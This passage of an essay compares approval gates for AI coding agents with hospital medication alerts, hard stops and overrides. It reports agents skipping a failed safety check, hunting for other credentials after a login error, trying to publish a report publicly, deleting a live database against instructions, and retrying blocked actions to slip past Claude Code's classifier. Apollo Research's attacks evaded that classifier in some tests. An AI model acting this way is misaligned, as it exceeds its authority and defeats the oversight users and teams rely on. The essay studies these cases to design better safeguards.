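> Target: 14 branches on the shared server `origin`. Other people created 9 of them.
>
> Effect: These branches will disappear from the server for the whole team. Three contain work that isn't in the main version of the project.
>
> Undo: This computer has copies of 12 branches and can restore them. It has no copy of the other 2.
>
> Not in your request: You wrote "clean up old branches". You didn't mention the server or other people's branches.
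>
> Options: delete only my local branches; delete all 14 from the server; cancel.

Ordinary software can fill in the target, the effect and the undo line from the command, the server and the project's history. It shouldn't take them from the agent, which may be treating all 14 branches as the user's. The line about the request is harder to automate because it requires deciding what the user's words cover. A cautious design would quote the request next to the target and let the user compare them, as Hossain and colleagues did.

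The list of options replaces a yes-or-no question with a choice between two targets. This should make it harder to approve by reflex, since the user has to decide which branches they meant. It also lets them correct the agent without rejecting the whole task.

Nobody has tested this prompt. The experiments support showing the exact action and its consequence next to the user's own words, and the chemotherapy study supports naming a specific thing to check. The case for the undo line is weaker. Salerno and colleagues recommend making reversibility clearer, but they base this on interviews and a survey. The line could make people approve more readily, which would be harmless only if the undo worked.

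General warnings about the risks may do little. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review. They may be more careful people, but a diff also gives them something concrete to read.

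### Deciding in advance, or along the way

Yan compared asking users to approve every action with two alternatives. In one, a model handled routine actions and sent the rest to the user. In the other, users chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
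| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model handles routine actions | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than asking people to approve each action, mainly because people set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" instead of deciding in advance. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that these rules sent back to them, while people who were asked about every action approved only 40%. Perhaps setting the rules made users feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan recruited some extra participants for the rules group alone.

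Rules worked when people committed to them. A "never" rule blocked 31 overreaching actions without anyone having to read a prompt, while "allow" rules let 15 through.

A person can also approve an agent's work at checkpoints during a long task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places checkpoints where they should save the most time, given how often the agent makes mistakes and how long it takes to check and redo its work. Forty-eight people tried these checkpoints on shopping, image editing and a cooking game, and compared them with a single check at the end.

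Checkpoints cut the average time per task by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the agent went wrong early, because it hadn't yet built much on the mistake, but tasks took 4.5% longer than with a single check at the end when the agent went wrong late. Participants also spent 38% less time on each check, since they had to review only the latest steps.

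This finding is a better argument for approving plans than the 39% rejection rate, because a plan is the earliest checkpoint. But Zhou and colleagues measured time on tasks that the agent could redo. If nobody can undo an action, the user has to see the request before it runs, however much time a later check would save.

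## Limiting how often the check interrupts

Each request that a user must read before it runs leaves them less attention for the next one. Hospitals have long had this problem. Their prescribing software interrupts doctors with warnings all day, and doctors dismiss most of them.

### How often clinicians dismiss warnings

When a doctor orders warfarin, a blood thinner, the software compares the order with the patient's record and a database of drug risks. If the patient already takes warfarin, is allergic to it or takes a drug that interacts with it, a window pops up when the doctor tries to sign the order. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) describes a Baltimore hospital where the doctor could click "Override" or "Erase Order". One order could set off as many as 18 alerts. All alerts appeared in the same font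 and colour, so a severe interaction looked no different from a duplicate order.

Pharmacists see similar alerts when they review a prescription before dispensing it. In *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts*, Zhao, Schneider and Decker counted 93,010 alerts that 73 pharmacists overrode in three months. The software offered four reasons for an override, and pharmacists chose "Clinician Reviewed", the first button, 89.4% of the time. The most common alerts warned of duplicate drugs, often because the software counted expired prescriptions as active.

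Override rates for medication alerts have been high since researchers began measuring them. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (Van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

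An override can be the right decision. The patient may have taken the drug combination safely for years, or the doctor may plan to monitor its effects. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies in which reviewers examined overrides.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
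| Allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The ranges are wide partly because each study set its own criteria for an appropriate override. Most alerts can be unnecessary even when they are labelled "very severe". *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 such alerts. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Half of the alerts were for one combination of two types of blood thinner.

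Harm after an override is uncommon but not negligible. In three early studies that van der Sijs cites, adverse events followed 2.3% to 6% of overridden alerts. Two of those studies also assessed whether the harm was preventable, and preventable harm followed 0.8% of overrides in one and none in the other. At the 0.8% rate, preventable harm would follow 80 of every 10,000 overrides.

### Two explanations of alert fatigue

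People might start ignoring alerts because they get too many in total, or because too many of the alerts contain no new information. Removing even fairly useful alerts could help if the total is the problem, but if the problem is uninformative alerts, a hospital should remove those and can keep the rest.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested whether clinicians who received more alerts per visit, or more repeats, accepted a smaller share. They used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as a note that a flu vaccine was due, and 326,000 drug alerts. The researchers counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of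 reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer alerts.

The 30% figure implies a limit on how many reminders are useful. If a clinician gets four per visit instead of three, acceptance of each one falls to 0.7 of what it was. Four reminders then produce only as many acceptances as 2.8 would have at the old rate, so the clinician accepts fewer in total than with three. The median in this study was 3.2 per visit, so if the extra reminders caused the drop, adding one more would already have reduced the total a typical clinician accepted.

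The low acceptance rate for repeated alerts may have little to do with fatigue. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder once dismissed 87.9% of its repeats, and for drug alerts the figure was 99.9%. A clinician who dismisses the same reminder every time will have a low acceptance rate even if they remain just as attentive. Removing the repeats would still save time.

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether alerts lose their effect as people get used to them. They followed six new reminders from launch, and only one showed an early peak followed by a decline. It was a flu vaccine reminder, and patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and in an earlier study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

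Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit the idea that a higher total number of alerts lowers acceptance. Ancker and colleagues suspect that differences between patients, such as how many drugs they take, explain this. But these differences could also explain some of the other associations. The study provides less evidence about drug alerts themselves, because clinicians accepted under 1% of them, so acceptance had almost no room to fall.

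A high override rate doesn't establish that people are tired of alerts. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a way to measure alert fatigue. They argue that fatigue should raise override rates for all types of alert. If doctors wrongly dismiss one type more than others, they may be misjudging its importance, and explaining the danger more clearly could help more than reducing the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

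### Why most stops are false alarms

Even an accurate gate will raise mostly false alarms if dangerous actions are rare. In the notation used earlier, the share of its stops that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the chance that an action is dangerous, d the gate's catch rate and f its false alarm rate.

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A gate with the error rates of Claude Code's full classifier catches 83 of them and stops about 400 safe actions, so about 17% of the actions it stops are dangerous. A gate with the error rates of the classifier's first stage catches 93 dangerous actions but stops about 8,490 safe ones, so the share falls to about 1%. The table shows how this share changes with the frequency of dangerous actions.

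| Dangerous actions | Gate that catches 83%, with 0.4% false alarms | Gate that catches 93.4%, with 8.5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 0.1% |

Prescribing alerts fall within the same range. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit.

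If a person has to read every stop, the more sensitive gate may protect less. At ten seconds each, the first gate's 483 stops take 80 minutes to read, and the second's 8,585 take almost 24 hours. The second gate flags about ten more dangerous actions, but the person has to spot them among thousands of harmless ones.

The first gate flags 83% of dangerous actions, and the second, more sensitive gate flags 93.4%. The reader's catch rate is the share of these flagged actions that they correctly refuse. If the second gate's extra false alarms reduce that rate by more than about 11% (1 − 83/93.4), it lets more dangerous actions through than the first. In Anthropic's experiment, people's catch rate fell by about 70% over a session, perhaps partly from fatigue.

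Van der Sijs mentions an early proposal, given without a rationale, that clinicians should override no more than 40% of alerts. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and a gate catches 83% of the dangerous ones, it could meet this target only if it stopped no more than about 0.055% of safe actions, roughly a seventh of the false alarm rate of Claude Code's classifier.

### What happened when hospitals cut alerts

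In January 2014, the Baltimore hospital stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. The share of orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of those orders that clinicians erased in response rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

Even this small rise doesn't show that clinicians paid more attention. Among orders with a single alert, they accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts (2.1%) before the change and 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) afterwards. If they treated severe alerts just as before, they had been accepting only about 1.5% of the alerts that the hospital removed, and removing those would by itself raise the average acceptance rate.

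The alerts that the hospital did not change are a better test. Acceptance of duplicate-order alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. Perhaps too many unnecessary alerts remained. Duplicate-order alerts made up 77% of single alerts after the change, and the software raised them even for drugs that clinicians commonly reorder more than once a day.

Ranking alerts by severity appears to make clinicians much more likely to accept the most severe ones. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues, in which clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts where the software ranked them and 34% where it did not. But a rate of 100% suggests that clinicians may have been unable to dismiss those alerts, in which case it is weak evidence that they paid attention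 to them.

The strongest evidence for showing only important alerts comes from a randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, published in 2024. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues switched the units, in random order, to software that warned only of drug combinations considered high-risk. Use of those combinations fell by 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Patients also spent less time in intensive care, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU*. However, four of the nine units had not used interaction alerts before, so the 12% doesn't isolate the effect of removing alerts.

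A hospital can also keep a warning but stop requiring a response. Clinicians at an Iowa hospital used to get a pop-up when a patient had at least two drugs on hold for more than 48 hours. *Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* (2025) describes the hospital's switch to a passive notice. Clicks on the alert fell from 33,632 to 305 in six months. The median time on hold rose from 81.5 to 85.6 hours, which could be due to chance, and staff did not report more safety events. The pop-up had apparently achieved very little, so this isn't evidence that a hospital can safely make a useful alert passive.

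Machine learning can reduce alerts much further. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes a system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel that produced about a hundredth as many alerts as the hospital's older software and "over 8 times as many prescribing changes". This probably means eight times as many changes per alert, since otherwise each new alert would have been about 800 times as effective as an old one. If so, the new system led to only about a twelfth as many changes in total. Some of the lost changes may have been unnecessary, but others could have prevented harm.

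A high acceptance rate can also mislead. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, a machine learning system flagged 2.28% of prescriptions and prescribers accepted 56.55% of its alerts, but some accepted alerts led them to add a missing diagnosis to the record rather than change the drug. In *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, Graafsma, Murphy and van de Garde (2024) found that such systems reduced inappropriate alerts, but that no study had validated its model on outside data.

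Few studies measured whether patients were better off. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies comparing care with and without interaction alerts. The alerts influenced prescribing but did not significantly reduce the adverse interactions they targeted (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). The interval is wide, so a substantial benefit remains possible. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, which covers prescribing software more broadly, found moderately strong evidence that improved or targeted alerts reduce errors and adverse drug events.

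Removing the alerts that people override most often isn't necessarily safe either. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs found this hard to do across a whole hospital because doctors' knowledge and departments' monitoring of patients varied. Developers would face the same problem if they removed a warning for every user just because experienced programmers always dismiss it.

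### Which stops should reach a person

Sending a blocked action back to the agent, as Claude Code does, takes no human attention, but it makes sense only when the agent can find a safer route without new information or permission. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment failed a safety check, so the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. A gate can refuse the second attempt and leave the agent to find out why the check failed.

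At other stops, the agent needs an answer that only the user can give. Another agent in the log hit a login error and began searching files for other access tokens. It should have asked for access, because the choice of credentials wasn't its to make. The table lists suggested places for some stops.

| Blocked action | Who should deal with it | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skip a failed safety check | Agent | It can investigate the failure |
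| Post a script on an outside site to get help debugging | Agent | It can debug without publishing the script |
| Use a token found after a login error | User | Only the user can grant access |
| Cancel one of the user's two jobs | User | Only the user knows which one they meant |
| Delete branches from the team's server | Agent first, then user | It can offer to delete only local branches, but needs permission to do more |

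No hospital study tests this division, because a prescribing alert has no agent to go back to. The division also depends on whether the agent can recover from a refusal. Anthropic reports that Claude usually finds another path, whereas the small models that Sah and colleagues tested usually failed to find a safe one.

Returning a stop to the agent also gives it another chance to get a dangerous action past the check. Claude Code calls a person after three consecutive refusals. If the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing an overeager action each time, an agent that tries the same action three times has a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) of getting it through. The real figure should be lower because repeated judgments of the same action are probably not independent. Anthropic also instructs the agent not to work around a refusal. Still, if an action could do severe and irreversible harm,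 calling a person after the first refusal is safer than waiting for the third.

For ordinary actions, the limits on refusals should rarely cause needless interruptions. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 checked calls before false alarms alone brought it to the limit of 20 refusals in a session. It could reach the limit of three refusals in a row sooner if it kept retrying a harmless action that the classifier wrongly flagged. When Claude Code runs without a user present, it ends the task at either limit.

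The gate should also avoid asking the same question twice. If a user has refused to let the agent delete a branch, the agent shouldn't ask again an hour later. Reusing an approval is riskier, because many of the classifier's misses came from stretching an earlier approval to cover a new action. A stored approval should apply only to the same action on the same target, and only while the facts the user saw still hold.

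Some warnings don't need to interrupt work. Claude Code scans tool outputs for planted instructions and, if it finds something suspicious, adds a warning to what the agent reads. It does the same when a second agent returns work after taking suspicious actions. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* includes four studies of purely passive alerts in hospitals. All four found better prescribing, although none was randomized.

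People could receive less urgent warnings in batches. Van der Sijs suggests having a pharmacist or nurse review some alerts once a day instead of interrupting the doctor. An agent's user could likewise get a daily list of reversible actions that looked odd. Questions that need an answer can often wait for a natural break in the work. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* typically said they quickly dismissed badly timed alerts, such as those that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose.

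### Whether a model gets tired

Sending most stops to models helps only if models stay more reliable than people over many checks. Repeated checking has no obvious way to make a model less reliable, because checking one action doesn't change the model that checks the next. Claude Code's classifier also gets no information about how often it has raised an alarm, because its refusals reach the agent as tool results, which Anthropic leaves out of the classifier's input.

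The classifier has more to read as a session goes on, because the user's messages and the agent's tool calls accumulate. Anthropic suspects that the classifier does better with a shorter transcript partly because it is easier to read. But the test behind that suspicion added the agent's prose and tool output, so it doesn't show the effect of length alone. In the planted-command experiment, which gives more direct evidence, the classifier's catch rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

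But those commands were clearly dangerous, so they didn't test the classifier's main weakness, which is judging whether the user consented to an action. A long session contains more approvals that the classifier could wrongly apply to a new action, so it might let more unapproved actions through as the session goes on, even without anything like fatigue. Testing this would require planting unapproved actions late in sessions where the user had approved similar ones.

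## Setting hard stops and allowing overrides

Doctors can dismiss most prescribing alerts with a click, and they usually do. A hard stop is a block that the person or agent doing the task cannot dismiss. A mistaken hard stop is more harmful than a mistaken warning because it delays a correct action until someone lifts the block. An override, a permitted way to proceed, can shorten that delay, but if it is too easy to use, it also removes the protection.

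### A trial that ended early

Taking the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding much more likely. In 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began testing a block on prescribing the two together at two Philadelphia hospitals, and they published the results in 2010.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, most of them resident doctors, to two groups. In one group, clinicians who ordered either drug for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both at once, got a pop-up saying the order could not go through. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could get past it by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems, or by calling the pharmacist. Strom called this a "nearly hard stop". The other group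 had the hospitals' usual safeguard, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the interaction.

In the trial, the desirable response was not reordering the drug within 10 minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the block and 20 of 148 (13.5%) with usual care.

But four patients in the first group waited up to three days for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four was harmed, but the ethics board stopped the trial about a month early. The board had initially rejected the study because it thought the block was so certain to work that withholding it from the other group would be unethical.

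The 10-minute measure could not have revealed the problem, because a doctor who gave up on a necessary drug counted as a success, just like one who dropped a dangerous order. The delays were discovered because the board had required the researchers to monitor patients for harm.

The block may have done more good than harm, even though the trial ended early. With usual care, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the block led them to drop about 85 more, or 21 for each delay. If a delay were as harmful as a bleed, the block would have done more good than harm as long as more than 1 in 21 of those 85 orders would have caused a bleed. The trial didn't measure bleeding, and four delays are too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

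The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason. A pharmacist on the phone can accept a reason that a form's designers did not foresee.

### What reviews of hard stops found

Later research supports Strom's finding that a block changes what clinicians do. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes a Yale review of 32 articles, four of which compared hard stops with soft stops. A soft stop lets the user continue after acknowledging the warning and giving a reason. Hard stops worked better in three of the four studies, and the fourth found no difference.

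None of the studies compared how often the two kinds of stop led to adverse events, so we can't tell from the review whether delays like those in Philadelphia are common. Three of the ten studies that examined users' experience found poor acceptance, and in one of them users may have entered false data to avoid the block. In another study, users accepted the block, probably because it rarely appeared.

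There is little evidence on how prescribing alerts of any strength affect patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies. Of these, 58 found better prescribing, but only 11 reported patient outcomes. Seven of those 11 found a benefit. Of the other four, one found more infections after surgery and another was Strom's trial. Most of the 69 studies did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria.

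### The override at Vanderbilt

In December 2017, a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville died after a nurse used an override and retrieved the wrong drug. The *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) contains the findings of inspectors from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) and the hospital's response.

Charlene Murphey, 75, felt claustrophobic before a scan, so a doctor ordered Versed, a sedative whose generic name is midazolam. The order reached the hospital's dispensing system at 2:47 p.m., and the pharmacy verified it at 2:49.

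The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, went to an automated dispensing cabinet, a computer-controlled store of drugs. According to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*, she typed "VE" to find Versed, but it didn't appear because she needed to search for its generic name. She then used the override, which gave her access to many more drugs, and typed "VE" again. At 2:59 she took out the first drug on the list, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those a patient needs to breathe.

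Several warnings and checks could have stopped the error before or after that point.

| Stage | Warning or check | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override screen | A red box said that overrides were for urgent orders | Vaught continued |
| Removing the drug | The hospital classed vecuronium as high-alert | The cabinet required no extra precaution for an override |
| Handling the vial | The red cap read "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT" | Vaught did not recheck the drug's name |
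| Mixing the drug | Vecuronium is a powder, whereas Versed comes as a liquid | Vaught read the mixing directions on the back of the vial |
| Giving the drug | A barcode scan would have shown that Murphey had no order for vecuronium | Radiology had no barcode scanning |
| After the injection | A nurse could have watched Murphey's breathing | Hospital policy did not say how to monitor her, and Vaught left |

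The detail about the powder comes from PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*. Staff called the emergency team at 3:29, and Murphey died early the next morning.

The cabinet's override is meant to let a nurse get a drug in an emergency before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. Vaught didn't need that, because the pharmacy had verified the Versed ten minutes earlier. She couldn't find the Versed in the cabinet, and the override let her take a drug that nobody had ordered. A better override would have waived the pharmacist's review but still compared the drug with the patient's orders.

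### What the hospital changed

In March 2018, the hospital removed vecuronium from the drugs available by override. It kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug, available because it judged that patients would be at greater risk if staff couldn't get it in an emergency. The hospital planned to review that choice every year.

The hospital made further changes after inspectors visited in the autumn of 2018. Staff could no longer find a paralysing drug on the override screen by typing its name. They had to type "PARA", which brought up only the hospital's four paralysing drugs. The cabinet would also display a warning that the drug stops the patient's breathing and that the patient must be on a ventilator. Nursing managers would check monthly whether nurses had done independent double checks for these drugs, until all of them had.

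The new search is the cleverest of these changes because it delays a nurse in an emergency only for a moment, and a nurse looking for Versed has no reason to type "PARA". The extra warning is less promising because Vaught had already missed a similar one on the vial. None of these changes would have helped her find the Versed, and barcode scanning in radiology was still pending when the inspectors visited.

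### Who was to blame

Vanderbilt said the error occurred because a staff member had "bypassed multiple safety mechanisms", according to Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan*. Prosecutors called the override reckless and charged Vaught with reckless homicide. Patient Safety Solutions reports that in March 2022 a jury acquitted her of that charge but convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult.

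Vaught admitted the mistake but said nurses used overrides every day. She told the nursing board that an upgrade to the hospital's records system was causing delays at the cabinets, and that the hospital had instructed nurses to use overrides to get around them. She said she couldn't even get a bag of fluids without an override. A former Vanderbilt nurse called by the prosecution also testified that nurses were having delays and could use overrides. Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied that the practice was widespread.

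A state investigator testified that the health department thought Vanderbilt carried a "heavy burden of responsibility", although the hospital received no punishment. ECRI's *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors* argues that prosecuting nurses won't prevent errors and will lead staff to hide them.

The strongest argument against Vaught is that reading the vial's label would have revealed the mistake, however she had obtained the vial. The override is weaker evidence of recklessness. If nurses needed an override to get a bag of fluids, they couldn't tell from the red warning box whether a particular drug was dangerous. A hospital that wants nurses to take such a warning seriously has to fix whatever makes them override it routinely.

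### What Claude Code does after a block

A gate for an agent can block an action outright, block it and let the agent look for a safer way, or leave the decision to a person. Claude Code's auto mode does all three.

| Situation | What Claude Code does | How the action could still go ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier blocks an ordinary action | Gives the agent the reason, so it can try another way or ask the user | The user gives clear permission |
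| Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | Returns to manual approval | The user approves the action |
| The same limit, with no user present | Ends the process | Someone has to step in later |
| The action is in a category that is never approved | Refuses, even if the user asks | The user leaves auto mode or runs the command by hand |

In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user to choose what to do next. The agent could have retried the internal drive without the user's input, but only the user could decide whether the report could go anywhere else.

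The classifier is never supposed to approve certain actions, even when an employee asks for an exception. These include sending code or secrets to outsiders, and companies can add others. A hard stop suits data leaks because nobody can reliably recall information once it is public, whereas waiting to publish it usually does little damage. With a hard stop, the classifier also doesn't have to decide whether a user consented, which is where it makes most of its mistakes.

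But the rule works only if the classifier recognizes the action. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, including attempts to leak data. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. These attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects from Claude by itself, so the 7% isn't a forecast for ordinary use. It does show that an agent can sometimes carry out a forbidden action. If the agent has no password for the customer database, however, it can't leak the data no matter how well it disguises the command.

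A user who runs a blocked command by hand makes a single exception to this hard stop, but leaving auto mode turns off the classifier for everything the agent does until the user switches back. The cabinet's override similarly gave Vaught access to far more than the drug she wanted.

Stopping an agent can also do harm, as the delays in Philadelphia did. Suppose an agent is replacing the password that a website uses to reach its database. It cancels the old password, and then the gate blocks the command to install the new one. The website goes down and stays down until someone notices. For jobs like this, the gate should check the whole sequence before the first step, and the developer should prepare a safe way to undo completed steps.

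### Instructions, approvals and blocks in practice

A written instruction is the weakest of these protections. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it in writing not to make any changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion on X and said it should never be possible.

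Masad announced that Replit was starting to separate development databases from production ones automatically and was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. Both measures limit what the agent can do, whereas Lemkin's instruction could work only if the agent obeyed it. With separate databases, an agent that ignored or misread the instruction during development would damage only a test copy.

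Human approval doesn't reliably prevent this kind of damage either. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It looked for harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, caused by actions the user had not explicitly requested. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions that used manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

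These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often agents cause serious harm overall. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Some harmful actions in the manual group may have run under a standing permission, with no prompt for the user to read.

Anthropic also gives an example of an enforced block. During a long session, one of its own agents tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a shared cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran, so nobody had to notice them among dozens of routine prompts. We can't tell from one success how many similar commands get through.

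### When to allow an override

An override is needed when the blocked action could sometimes be right and waiting for the usual check could do serious harm. Vanderbilt applied this test when it stopped allowing overrides for vecuronium but kept them for rocuronium. An agent might need a quick override to restart a failed payment system at night, but it would not need one to publish customer records, because that can wait until morning.

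A quick override should also waive only one check, for one action on one target, and then expire. For example, an engineer may have to skip a colleague's review to have the agent restart the payment system, but the gate can still confirm that the command restarts that system and does nothing else.

An agent should never be able to override its own hard stops. It can request an override and give its reasons, but a block that it can lift itself is only a soft stop. Someone who can be held accountable for the damage should decide. Users can approve changes to their own files, but changes to a colleague's job or a team's database need the owner's permission. The person who decides also has to be reachable, or the override won't prevent delays.

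### A second signature

A group of hospitals in Saudi Arabia adopted a stricter system after a prescriber, a pharmacist and a nurse all bypassed the same allergy alert and the patient was harmed. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* (Abu Esba, Al Moaiseib and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. If a doctor orders a drug that has previously caused the patient a severe reaction, the order can't proceed until another prescriber signs it. If the second prescriber agrees, the system automatically orders an emergency kit for treating a severe allergic reaction.

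The designers kept this block rare by applying it only when the drug exactly matches the recorded allergy and the record includes a severe symptom, such as throat swelling. They voted to exclude related drugs because many patients can take them safely and blocking them would cause unnecessary interruptions.

Abu Esba and colleagues had no results yet, so we don't know whether the second signature prevents harm. It is a primed check, because the second prescriber knows that a colleague wants to go ahead. Three people had already failed to stop the original error, so a fourth could too. The emergency kit is a useful precaution because it doesn't depend on the second prescriber being right. The equivalent for an agent would be an automatic backup whenever someone approves a risky deletion.

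### What to record

A record of an override should let someone else judge later whether it was justified. For the payment system, it might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Exact action and target | Restart `payments-api` in production |
| Rule that blocked it | Agents may not restart production systems |
| Reason for the override | The system has stopped responding and customers can't pay |
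| Who approved it, and what they saw | The engineer on call, 3:12 a.m., after reading the error log |
| Limits | One restart, before 3:30 a.m. |
| Result | Payments resumed at 3:14 a.m. |

The software should fill in as much of this as it can. The doctor who ordered amphotericin for the wrong patient typed that he had a specialist's approval, and the pharmacy believed him. A link to the specialist's own entry would have shown which patient the approval was for.

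Refused actions need a record too. Abu Esba and colleagues plan to have a pharmacist and an allergist review both cancelled and approved orders. The review will last two years because severe reactions are rare. Reviewing only the approved orders could reveal patients who received a dangerous drug, but not those who went without a necessary one.

The reasons people give for overriding can also reveal faults in the system. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on dispensing cabinets, discusses a proposal to make nurses state why they need a drug before they can override. Administrators could then find and fix any technical causes of overrides. If Vanderbilt's nurses had repeatedly entered "can't find Versed", someone might have made the cabinet accept brand names.

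## Finding out why people go around the check

A workaround is an informal way of getting work done while avoiding a required step. An override leaves a record that someone can review, but the record of a workaround may look normal. If a nurse tapes a copy of a patient's wristband barcode to her cart and scans the copy, the software logs a correct identification, although nobody has checked who is in the bed. Researchers therefore had to watch nurses work to learn about workarounds and why nurses use them.

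### How nurses got around the scanner

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied barcode scanning at five American hospitals from 2003 to 2006. They watched nurses give drugs, interviewed staff, sat in on hospital meetings and, at one hospital, joined a team that worked out how each step could fail. They also read a month of override logs from the other four hospitals, covering about 308,000 doses. No single method would have found everything, because an observer can see a nurse skip a scan without learning why, and the logs include reasons but don't show when a nurse scanned a copy of a barcode.

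The researchers identified 15 types of workaround. Seven leave out a step, such as scanning the wristband or reading the drug's name before scanning it. One changes the order of steps, so that the nurse records a dose before the patient has swallowed it. The other seven add a step or change how nurses carry one out, for example by muting the alarm so it doesn't disturb patients.

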